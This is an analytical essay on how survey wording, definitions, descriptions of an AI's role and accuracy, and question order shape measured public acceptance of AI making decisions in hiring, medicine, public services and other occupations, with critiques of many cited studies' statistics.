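| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |

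At the call centre, "artificial intelligence" got the lowest ratings and "sophisticated statistical model" the highest of any machine. At the factory, the statistical model came last, so no name makes a machine more acceptable everywhere. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people are used to machines assigning work and don't think much about the name, but that when a machine does something they find objectionable, they look harder for clues about it, and the name is one of the few they have.

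Only 40 to 48 people saw each combination, so some of these gaps are uncertain. At the call centre, five of the ten comparisons with "artificial intelligence" were statistically significant: "algorithm" and "statistical model" on both fairness and trust, and "robot" on trust alone. Only the two for "statistical model" would remain significant after a strict correction for making ten comparisons. The 0.74-point fairness gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" may well be real, but confirming it would take a bigger sample.

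The name had no effect on a third measure, a set of seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal and whether the process was free of bias. Langer's team thinks small effects may cancel out when researchers average several questions. People may also be unable to infer from a name whether Chris can appeal.

Langer's team also concluded that their choice of term could have determined whether they confirmed an earlier result by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an "algorithm" for assigning work. They found no significant difference for "robot" or "computer program" either, but participants trusted the machine significantly less than a human manager under the other four names.

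That conclusion is a little too strong. One of the four names was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something other than the word must explain why the results differ. Trust in the "robot" (5.14) was also only 0.2 points above trust in the "AI" (4.94), well within the margin of error. This is true even though only one of them differed significantly from the manager.

Langer didn't test the word "chatbot." Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared it with "algorithm" in two preregistered studies, committing to their plans before collecting data. In the first, 115 people stated their preferences among human advice and advice from systems with various names, for predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to one name and one task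 and measured weight on advice, as Logg's team had.

People preferred the "algorithm" to the "chatbot" and followed its advice more. This held for both stock prices and attraction, although Castelo's work would suggest that people see stock prices as objective and attraction as subjective. Like Logg's findings, these results are about taking advice, not handing over a decision.

In five studies with 1,167 participants, people also used an algorithm more in financial or healthcare tasks when it was labelled "learning" (*Preventing algorithm aversion*, 2025). Unlike a mere change of name, though, this label suggests that the system improves over time, which people can reasonably take into account.

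### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics of AI coverage often object that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people about what the technology can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes opinions. The final sample of 815 Americans from Prolific answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

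Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. For each technology, one group read a version that described it in human-like terms and another read a version that did not. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

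Several questions were about AI replacing people. Participants said whether they thought AI would manage medical treatment as well as human doctors in 10 to 20 years, and whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor. They answered similar questions about teachers, and also said whether they thought AI would replace human experts and human interaction in general.

The human-like language made little or no difference. Hou's team used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With both technologies combined, they found evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including preferences between human and AI doctors and between human and AI teachers. The data were inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI would match teachers' competence. Among people who read about language models, there was weak evidence of an effect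 on that outcome, but with 13 outcomes, one weak result could easily be chance.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they had a much more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions. But their overall views on replacing human workers didn't change. The data were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect on these views than if they had one. Participants also answered the same replacement questions before and after reading, so some may have repeated their earlier answers. It is therefore hard to tell whether human-like language is harmless or whether opinions about AI doctors and teachers are difficult to shift in one sitting.

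These results are compatible with Langer's, because Hou and colleagues mostly changed the language around the technology and gave people pages of information about it, whereas Langer's participants were given little more than its name. Pollsters can probably worry less about whether an AI "analyses" or "reads" an application than about whether to call it an AI.

### Adding AI to a question about an institution

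Some surveys mention the technology only as a detail in a question about something else. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) adapted questions from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions. Some respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of American companies to do what is best for society. Others got the same question about companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems", or that use machine learning algorithms, smartphone apps or various kinds of staff training.

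Collins and Jones collected 18,758 responses through Google Surveys between July 2020 and April 2021, with a separate sample for each version. Mentioning AI lowered average trust in the people running police precincts from 4.53 to 3.73, in those running companies from 3.76 to 3.34, and in those running hospitals from 4.38 to 4.02. For government agencies, which people trusted least to begin with, it raised trust slightly, from 3.05 to 3.24.

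"Machine learning algorithms" also lowered trust, to 3.98 for the police and 3.47 for companies, but a little less than "Artificial Intelligence systems" did. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, the margin of error for comparing the two terms would be about 0.2. The difference between the terms is within that margin for companies and only just outside it for the police.

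Trust also fell when the question mentioned companies that give workers implicit bias training, which is meant to make people aware of their unconscious prejudices. Those companies scored 3.29, slightly below companies that use AI, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with AI. The extra words may also change which institutions people have in mind. In 2020, "companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems" might have made people think of Facebook more than a local bakery. If so, the two groups were rating different companies, and the gap isn't purely a framing effect.

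Collins and Jones did not define AI. They argue that even professionals don't agree on a definition, and the survey tool limited each question to 175 characters. They acknowledge that respondents may have had different things in mind.

### Defining AI before asking about it

The obvious remedy is to tell respondents what "AI" means. The methods supplement to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a small test of five definitions. FrameWorks, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, did this research between 2022 and 2024. It first asked 250 people to define AI. Some described a machine that imitates human intelligence, some a product of human programming, some a kind of computation, and some a sentient, independent being. If they had then been asked about an AI judge, they would have had very different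 things in mind.

Participants then rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI is designed to search for patterns in data". After some unrelated questions, each read one of the five definitions and rated the same statements again. All five described AI as a way to find patterns or connections in large amounts of data. People's understanding, as FrameWorks scored it, improved after they read a definition, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions were a plain one, which described AI as a computer process for identifying patterns, and one that added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness "like humans do".

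This is weak evidence for choosing between definitions, because only about 50 people read each one. Everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed just from seeing the statements twice. People who have just read that AI has no consciousness are also naturally less likely to agree that it can develop it.

In the interviews and focus groups that followed, some interviewees who had thought that AI might one day take over seemed reassured on reading that it isn't conscious, according to the FrameWorks Institute. FrameWorks considers that a success, since it wants to move the conversation towards things people can control. But in a poll, a definition that reassures people could raise acceptance of an AI judge before they see the question. FrameWorks warns that the same definition might also make AI seem objective and free of error, which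 could have a similar effect.

The advice has since changed slightly. The definition in the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) adds that AI uses patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", and the toolkit discourages wording that implies AI decides on its own. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it would confuse respondents in a survey about replacing people, because they would read that AI supports decisions and then be asked whether it should make them.

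A definition written for a survey might look like this:

> In this survey, "AI" means computer systems that learn from data, such as those that filter spam, spot bank fraud, recommend films or answer questions in a chat window. Please do not think of the robots you may have seen in films.

The main benefit of defining AI for respondents is that their answers are easier to compare. Differences between young and old people, or between this year and next, are less likely to come from different ideas of what AI is. Repeating the definition helps people who skim or forget. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), shows its definitions at the start and again at the top of every page that uses the terms.

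Giving respondents a definition makes a survey less realistic. Voters don't get one before they react to news of an AI judge, and if film robots are part of why they object, those robots are part of public opinion. Telling people not to think of film robots may also remind them of film robots. The examples in the definition may also skew answers, because spam filters and film recommendations are familiar and mostly harmless, and Kramer's kidney exchange experiments suggest that learning about existing uses can make people more favourable to AI. A spam filter is also a poor guide to a system capable of replacing a judge.

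*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), the paper on the Swiss surveys, cautions that its findings depend on the definition participants received, and recommends experiments that vary it. The simplest such experiment is a split ballot in which only half the respondents see the definition. The report should give both figures if acceptance differs between the halves, and otherwise the pollster can ignore the definition's effect.

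### Keeping the same word

The right word depends on what the survey is for. A survey of how the public would react to a real proposal should use the word the government or company would use, which is now usually "AI", and leave it undefined. A survey comparing attitudes to several specific systems should describe what each one does and use the same name throughout. A survey measuring change should use the earlier survey's word and its definition, if it had one, even if both now sound dated.

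Translation makes this harder. Langer's experiments were in English, and the researchers note that "robot" and "artificial intelligence" may be closer in meaning in some languages than in others. Differences between countries in a European poll could therefore come partly from differences in what the translated words mean.

If a tracking poll has to change its wording, it should run the old and new versions as a split ballot in the same wave. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of the new wording, and researchers can adjust later results for it. Pew did not do this when it changed its wording in 2022, as far as its published trend shows.

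Without an overlap, two polls that use different words should not be read as a trend. In a single survey, Langer's participants rated the fairness of a machine evaluating a call centre worker at 3.74 on average when it was called an algorithm and 3.00 when it was called an AI. If a 2020 poll had used the first word and a 2026 poll the second, the same drop could be mistaken for people turning against machines in the workplace.

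## Saying how much is handed over and how good the machine is

A question can name the decision and the machine and still leave respondents to guess how much of the decision the machine would take over and how well it would do the job. "Should AI be used in hiring?" could refer to software that ranks applications for a recruiter or software that rejects applicants without human review. Either could be better or worse than the recruiter.

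### From advice to AI alone

The possible roles fit roughly on a scale with four steps. For a loan, the wording might be:

| Who decides | Wording |
|---|---|
| A person alone | "A loan officer decides whether you get the loan." |
| A person, with AI advice | "An AI recommends whether you should get the loan, and a loan officer decides." |
| AI, with a person checking | "An AI decides whether you get the loan. A loan officer checks every decision and can overturn it." |
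| AI alone | "An AI decides whether you get the loan, and no person reviews the decision." |

AI advice is a form of augmentation, where the AI helps a person who still does the task, while AI alone is automation, where the AI does the task instead. AI with a person checking falls between the two, depending on how carefully the person checks. An officer who approves 300 decisions an hour is hardly a safeguard, unlike one who reads every file. If a question mentions only "human oversight", respondents could have either kind of officer in mind.

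*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a December 2022 survey of 11,004 US adults on Pew Research Center's panel. In it, 71% opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions and 7% supported it, while 41% opposed using AI to review job applications. Opposition was 30 points lower for the smaller role, but "reviewing" is a vague word. Some respondents may have pictured a tool that sorts applications, while others pictured software that discards nine in ten before a recruiter opens the rest, and so makes most of the hiring decisions.

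Answers can differ even when the AI's role is much the same. Pew also found that 55% opposed and 14% favoured employers using AI's analysis of workers' performance to decide whether to fire someone, while 47% opposed and 22% favoured using it to decide promotions. The gap is probably because losing a job is much worse than missing a promotion.

In a more personal question, 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Rejection was nearly as high as for AI making the final decision, although "help" suggests a modest role. Respondents were thinking about their own applications, and almost all of them picked a side, whereas 22% had taken no side on the final decision. Because the questions differ in kind, comparing the 66% with the 41% for AI review doesn't show that people dislike AI help more than AI review.

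Haesevoets and colleagues report three studies with British respondents in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024). Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to give these decision-makers input and advice rather than decide by itself, and thought it better suited to less ideologically charged decisions.

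The study also examined whether a decision's legitimacy comes from whose views went into it, the fairness of the process or the quality of the result. Respondents thought AI added less legitimacy than people did, but what it did add came mostly from results, as it did for human experts. This matches how people tend to see advisers, who can be useful without a right to rule.

Asking how much weight AI should have in a decision can separate people who want it to have a small say from those who want no AI at all. If asked only whether AI should decide, both groups would probably answer no. Weight is harder to picture, though, because it isn't obvious what an AI with a fifth of the say in a planning decision would do. The Swiss surveys found that the level of control people prefer can also shift over time, so a tracking poll should describe each level in the same words every year.

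### When people can also see accuracy and cost

Findings differ on how much human involvement reassures people. Bigman and Gray found less aversion to a machine that only advises, while Kramer's team found that a human override made no difference. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, examined the human's share of the decision alongside other features people might care about.

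In December 2019, members of a British online panel took part in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options, each with several features whose values are set at random. The panel members compared pairs of systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. About 2,000 people made five choices each about visas. Roughly half then considered parking permits under a policy that gave officials little discretion, and the others under one that gave them a lot.

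The result for each feature is an average marginal component effect. This is the change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature moves from a reference value to another, averaged over the random combinations of everything else. In percentage points, some of the effects were:

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
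| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy mattered to people several times as much as human involvement. For parking permits where officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred a human share of only 25%, perhaps because some trusted the algorithm more than a council official who could show favouritism.

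People may care more about who decides than these results suggest. All the systems used AI, and even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, an administrator "processes the application", so nobody could choose a system with no AI or one with no person. The decisions were also about permits, which matter less than prison sentences. And it is easy to see that 99% accuracy is better than 80%, while a human making 75% of a decision is about as hard to imagine as the weights in the Haesevoets studies.

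Still, the contrast with Pew may partly reflect what respondents knew about accuracy. Pew gave them no information on it, so some of their opposition to AI making the final decision may have been a guess that it would choose badly. If so, people who are told the accuracy should see less need for a human to correct errors. But if people valued a human mainly for catching errors, the human share should have mattered more when the algorithm was less accurate, and Horvath and colleagues found little sign that it did.

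### An AI as good as a doctor

Telling people that a machine performs as well as a person shows more clearly whether they object to the machine or to its mistakes. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports ten studies on screening, diagnosis and treatment. Participants were less likely to use a medical service from an AI than from a comparable human provider, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the reverse. In five of the studies they knew that the two were equally accurate, so expecting more errors from the AI doesn't fully explain their preference.

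The researchers traced this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about you. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. According to Longoni and Bonezzi's abstract, the resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI supported a human provider's decision rather than replacing it. A survey question can include or leave out any of these conditions without its author noticing. For example, "Would you let an AI diagnose patients?" should get more favourable answers than "Would you let an AI diagnose you?"

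Three of the experiments also covered an AI that was better than the human. Participants rated their preference between two providers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. The first provider was always human, and the second was either another human or an AI. The second provider's record was equal to the first's, slightly better or much better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the AI was better, people on average preferred it:

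| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

They objected to the original paper's statement that participants resisted medical AI even when its performance was superior. Longoni's team had instead compared how much support a better human and an equally good AI each won over the first provider. The human won more, which is a kind of resistance, but it did not stop people from choosing the AI.

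In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues said they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI. In a compensatory decision, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. On this account, people count it against a provider that it is a machine, as they would a higher price, but enough accuracy can outweigh this. Under a non-compensatory rule, people would reject a machine however accurate it was.

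In a conjoint experiment, participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price. The automated option had an average value of −29.8, close in size to the 26.5 for accuracy and much larger in size than the −2.2 for price. But preferences for provider type varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the machine at the same accuracy and price.

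Larger collections of studies suggest that people are more reluctant to accept AI in medicine than in many other areas. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, against 1.6 in Bigman and Gray's driving study. With an average of 0.21, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI only about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often a product of how researchers study it.

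### 940 occupations, each rated twice

*Performance or Principle* (October 2025), by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, extends the question of performance to the whole labour market. The study, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, covers 2,357 US adults and 940 occupations. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly selected occupations and rated them.

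*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reproduces much of the questionnaire. Respondents first judged, "Given current capabilities", whether AI should assist workers with the core tasks of the job and whether it should fully automate them. They then rated both ideas again, imagining an AI that could outperform humans in those tasks at a much lower cost.

Majorities supported automation in 30% of the occupations with AI as it was at the time, and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. Support for augmentation extended to nearly all occupations, so AI's role affected support more than its performance did.

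These are percentages of occupations, not of Americans. An occupation counts as supported whether 51% or 95% of its raters were in favour. Each occupation also counts once, however many people work in it, so the 58% doesn't mean that the public would automate 58% of jobs.

The figures for single occupations are very rough, because 23,570 ratings over 940 occupations come to about 25 raters each. For a share near one half, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/25), or about 20 percentage points. If 45% of all Americans supported automating some job, a group of 25 would still show a majority in favour about 31% of the time. A newspaper that reports the figure for a particular job is mostly reporting noise, unless the job is near the top or bottom of the list.

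The totals are much more reliable than the estimates for individual occupations, because errors in those estimates mostly cancel out. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 33% for current AI and 55% to 61% for advanced AI. Misclassified occupations probably move both totals slightly towards 50%, so the real increase is probably slightly larger than the measured one.

A bigger problem is that the imagined AI was both better and much cheaper, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in support was for quality and how much for savings. A family that would welcome a better tutor might feel insulted by a cheaper one. Respondents also judged "current capabilities" by their own idea of what AI can do, which would differ between someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and someone who uses one daily at work.

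### Asking the same person twice

All of Friis and Riley's respondents rated current AI first and advanced AI second. Asking the same people both questions gives a more precise estimate of the change. If their two answers have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average change is (1 − *r*) times what it would be with two separate groups of the same size. With *r* = 0.6, the repeated design is as precise as one with separate groups two and a half times as big, which helps a lot when each occupation has 25 raters.

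But respondents can also tell from the second question what the study is about. Somebody who has just said no to an AI accountant, and then reads that the AI is now better and cheaper, can see that the researchers want to know whether this changes the answer. Some people will change their answer to oblige, which psychologists call a demand effect. Horvath and colleagues gave each person only one of their two parking tasks partly to avoid this.

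Other respondents may repeat their no to stay consistent, which would make the increase look too small. Friis and Riley's totals don't show which tendency was stronger. Kramer's team also asked people twice but had a partial check, because answers about scenarios that the article didn't cover hardly changed. A more direct check is to ask some respondents only about the advanced AI. If their support matched that of people who had rated current AI first, the order would not have biased the results.

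### Objections that fade and objections that don't

Friis and Riley distinguish performance-based objections to AI, which fade if the AI is good enough, from principle-based objections, which remain however good it is. To identify principle-based objections, they asked respondents to rate seven statements about each occupation from 1 to 7, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the ratings into a score for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in that occupation is wrong in itself.

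The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists occupations with high and low scores. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by people who look after children (5.86), couples and family therapists (5.64), judges and other officials who hear administrative cases (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17 and transportation planners 2.38. Friis and Riley classed 12% of occupations as off-limits and concluded that, for most occupations, resistance comes from concerns about performance that fade as AI improves.

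The 12% depends on how many people rated each occupation. An occupation counted as repugnant only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its average lay above the neutral midpoint of 4. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, the interval for 25 raters would extend about 0.7 points each way, so an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to qualify. One at 4.4 would go into a middle category that Friis and Riley call ambivalent. With 250 raters and the same average, it would probably have counted as repugnant.

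The claim about most occupations is also too strong. Before the improvement, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. With a better and cheaper AI, that fell by 28 points to 42%, so the improvement won majority support in only two in five of those occupations. Only 12% of all occupations were clearly repugnant to automate. In the remaining 30% or so, a better AI didn't win a majority, but most people weren't clearly appalled either. Perhaps respondents didn't quite believe in the hypothetical AI, or were worried about the workers, which is neither an objection to the machine's performance nor a belief that using it is inherently wrong.

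*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, seems to point the other way. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. An earlier version of the abstract reports this pattern for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, three of the four uses studied. The researchers take this insensitivity to consequences as a sign of moral conviction, and conclude that people's reasons often come after their intuition.

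The researchers also found that one underlying attitude explained people's answers better than separate attitudes to each use did, so someone who condemns AI art tends to condemn AI lawyers too. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they also found that 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralised AI at least as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. This is evidence of how journalists write about AI, not of what the public accepts.

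Friis and Riley find that most resistance fades when AI performs better, while Oldemburgo de Mello's team finds that most opponents say better performance would not change their minds. Both can be true because the percentages have different bases. Suppose 40 people in 100 support automating a job and 60 oppose it. If 35 of the 60 opponents would never change their minds, they are a clear majority of opponents. But if the other 25 change their minds when the AI improves, support rises to 65 and the job counts as one the public would automate. In general, if *o* is the share of the public that opposes a use and *c* is the share of those opponents who would never change their minds, a majority can still come to accept it as long as *o* × *c* is below one half.

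In the preprint's surveys, opponents made up between 6% and 44% of respondents, depending on the use, so they would be a minority even if none of them ever changed their minds. In the introduction to a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello stresses that the people who moralise AI are a minority.

The two projects also asked about different things. Art, companionship and the law are among the most contested uses of AI, and two of them resemble occupations on Friis and Riley's off-limits list, which includes therapists and judges. Most of the 940 occupations are much less contested, and few people have strong convictions about transportation planning, for example. A single general attitude toward AI is also compatible with wide differences between occupations, just as some students can do better than others in every exam even though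 some exams are harder.

There is still dispute over how far to believe what people say about themselves. Opponents who say that no evidence would change their minds are predicting their own reaction, and may just be stressing how much they dislike the idea or doubting that the evidence would be honest. But agreeing to an imaginary AI commits people to nothing, so a parent might accept a hypothetical childcare robot that outperforms humans and then refuse a real one with excellent test results.

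Questions about whole occupations may also be too broad. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about using generative AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One academic accepted it for getting the key points for a lecture but not for writing the whole lecture. Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the occupations where AI is capable but people object, while Eriksson's participants rated detecting financial fraud 5.60 out of 7 for acceptability, one of the higher ratings. Detecting suspicious transactions is only part of an examiner's job, and people may want a person to decide whom to accuse. With 25 raters, the difference could also be due to chance.

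### What would settle it

A good test would ask the same people about the same uses, vary the AI's performance over a wide range, and check whether those who say they would never change their minds do so. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in May 2026 that comes close. They planned to randomly assign about 1,500 US adults to questions about either AI judges or autonomous weapons, with the AI acting either alone or under a human who can authorise or override each decision.

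Participants first choose between a human system and an AI system with the same outcomes. The AI's advantage then grows in steps from 1% to 30%, and up to 100% for those who still refuse it. The smallest improvement at which someone chooses the AI is their switching point, and anyone who refuses at every level is a "never-switcher". Participants repeat this separately for the system's performance, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. Someone who accepts a cheaper AI judge therefore can't be doing so merely because the question also described it as fairer. Friis and Riley's wording could not rule this out.

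If many people refused an AI judge that was twice as good, whether or not a human could overrule it, the most likely explanation would be that they object in principle to machines judging court cases. If most of them accepted it once a human could overrule it, their objection would be to giving up control. The researchers can also use eight statements about matters such as accountability and dignity to compare what people call wrong with what they later refuse.

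One weakness of this design is that the improvements always increase. After the second step, participants know a better offer is coming, and may hold out for it or accept a number that feels respectable. Giving each person one improvement, chosen at random, would avoid this but require far more people.

To measure more than stated opinions, the researchers also let participants change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such AI, for example Stop Killer Robots. Participants earn the largest bonus, 75 cents, by leaving the sum unchanged, so protesting costs them money. But the choice takes effect for only one participant in about 1,500, so the expected cost of protesting is a small fraction of a cent, which would deter only people with very weak convictions.

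### Putting the role and the performance into the question

A survey question about a particular system should state who makes the decision, what a human checker does, and how good the AI is compared with the person it would replace. "An AI that outperforms humans" leaves people to guess what the AI does better. "In tests, the AI wrongly refused 4 applicants in 100 and officials wrongly refused 7" is more specific, and respondents are more likely to believe it. The question should give a separate figure for fairness, because people may not associate it with accuracy. In Pew's survey, 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 71% opposed letting it make the final hiring decision. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of adults held both views.

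A survey can reasonably leave out how well the AI performs if it aims to learn how people react from their own assumptions alone. Telling respondents that the AI is as good as a person isolates the preference for a human as such, as in Longoni's experiments. Telling them that the AI is better shows whether they will give up that preference for better performance. A question about a perfect AI, like IE University's 2025 question about a flawless boss, shows only how people respond to the extreme case, and many respondents may not believe the premise.

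A survey meant to guide policy should vary both the AI's role and its described performance, because a government can usually adjust both. Three roles (advice, a checked decision and AI alone) combined with three descriptions of performance (none, equal to a human and better than a human) make nine versions. With 1,800 respondents, 200 would see each version, and each version's percentage would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing two roles across all three descriptions would put 600 people on each side, and the difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

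It takes many more people to test whether better performance matters more for an AI that acts alone than for one that advises. The test compares two differences, so with 200 people per version its margin of error is about 14 points. A pollster who needs that answer should use fewer versions with more people in each. A pollster who can run only one version should describe the system the government or company actually proposes, including its role and tested error rate, and publish that wording next to the percentage.

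## What comes before the question: order, comparison with people, and arguments for or against

Few people have a ready opinion on whether an AI should choose between job applicants. When a survey asks, they form one from whatever comes to mind, which depends partly on the earlier questions. Someone who has just answered five questions about identity theft will think about an AI recruiter differently from someone who has just answered five about unfair bosses.

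What comes before a question matters most when the question doesn't mention a person. "Should an AI decide who gets the job?" leaves each respondent to choose what to compare the AI with. One may imagine a recruiter who reads every application carefully, and another a manager who favours relatives. An earlier question or an introductory sentence can push them all towards the same comparison without changing the question's wording.

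Researchers change what respondents have in mind in at least three ways, which reports often lump together:

| Treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing the order | The same question about an AI recruiter comes before or after one about human recruiters |
| Naming the human comparison | "Should an AI, instead of a human recruiter, decide who gets the job?" |
| Supplying an argument | "Human recruiters often favour people like themselves. Should an AI decide who gets the job?" |

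If changing the order of the questions changes the answers, that is clearly a framing effect, because every respondent gets the same questions. But an argument may tell respondents something they didn't know, and then it is reasonable for them to change their answer.

### Changing the order

Survey researchers have long known that the order of questions can change the answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in communist reporters to send home the news as they saw it. 37% said yes when this question came first, and 73% did when it followed one about whether a communist country such as Russia should let in American reporters. Most people had said yes to the American reporters and then seemed to feel that fairness required the same answer for the communist ones.

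Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% when the question about communist reporters came first and 75% when it came second. Tolerance of these reporters had therefore risen by 18 points in the first order and by 2 points in the second. Most order effects are much smaller, but even a modest one can distort a trend.

Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues tested how order affects answers to a question about AI. More than 11,000 people took part in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, one of two 2026 announcements of the results. The researchers preregistered the experiment, and the polling company YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels.

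Participants estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, once if AI ran the process and once if human recruiters did. A random half answered about AI first and the other half about humans first. People who answered about AI first were more concerned about discrimination, by both AI and human recruiters, than people who answered about humans first.

Stoeckel's explanation is that people judge each decision-maker by comparison with the other. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, he says the comparison can make AI look better even if it is still biased. He also warns that people who want the public to accept AI may point to human officials' failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

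That explanation is plausible, but people trying to keep their answers consistent could also produce shifts in these directions. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 10, people who rate AI first put the risk of discrimination at 6, and people who rate humans first put it at 4. If everyone then keeps their second answer close to their first, the AI-first group might give humans a 5 and the humans-first group might give AI a 5. Concern about humans would then be higher, and concern about AI lower, than when each was rated first, as in the experiment.

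Suppose the first ratings are the other way round, 4 for AI and 6 for humans. If comparing the two makes the difference seem larger, the AI-first group might give humans a 7 and the humans-first group might give AI a 3. These shifts are in the same direction as before. Telling the two explanations apart requires the average rating of each decision-maker when rated first and when rated second, which the announcements don't include.

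They don't give the size of the shifts either. With about 5,500 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages is just under 2 points, so a preregistered and statistically significant effect could still be too small to matter to a pollster. In a single country, with roughly 700 people in each half, the margin would be about 5 points. The pooled result could therefore be reliable even if the differences between countries were mostly noise.

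The experiment also changed slightly more than the order. Asking how likely human recruiters are to discriminate reminds people that recruiters do discriminate, so the question works partly as an argument. A neutral question about human recruiters, such as how many people usually sit on an interview panel, might have had less effect. The experiment measured how much discrimination people expected. Stoeckel's suggestion that the comparison could make people more open to AI decisions is a reasonable guess, but someone can expect less discrimination from an AI and still want a person to decide.

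### Naming the person the AI would replace

Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, $27 against $19. When each student saw only one dictionary, the one that looked new got higher offers, $24 against $20. Without the other dictionary, few people could tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

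An AI's error rate is hard to judge without a comparison. If an AI recruiter turns away 5 good applicants in 100, most people can't say whether that is bad until they learn how many a human recruiter turns away, but they know at once that the recruiter is a machine. A question that describes only the AI may therefore exaggerate people's objection to machines and understate how much performance matters to them.

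A split ballot can compare people with AI without showing any respondent both. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, did this in an online survey of 2,100 people in Hungary. Everyone read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. A random half read that a human was involved in the decisions, and the other half read that an automated system was.

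People trusted decisions more when humans were involved, except in financial investment. The exception fits the results of Castelo's Facebook advertisements for financial advice. The experiment had about 1,050 people in each half, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. That is well below the average aversion of 0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found across many studies.

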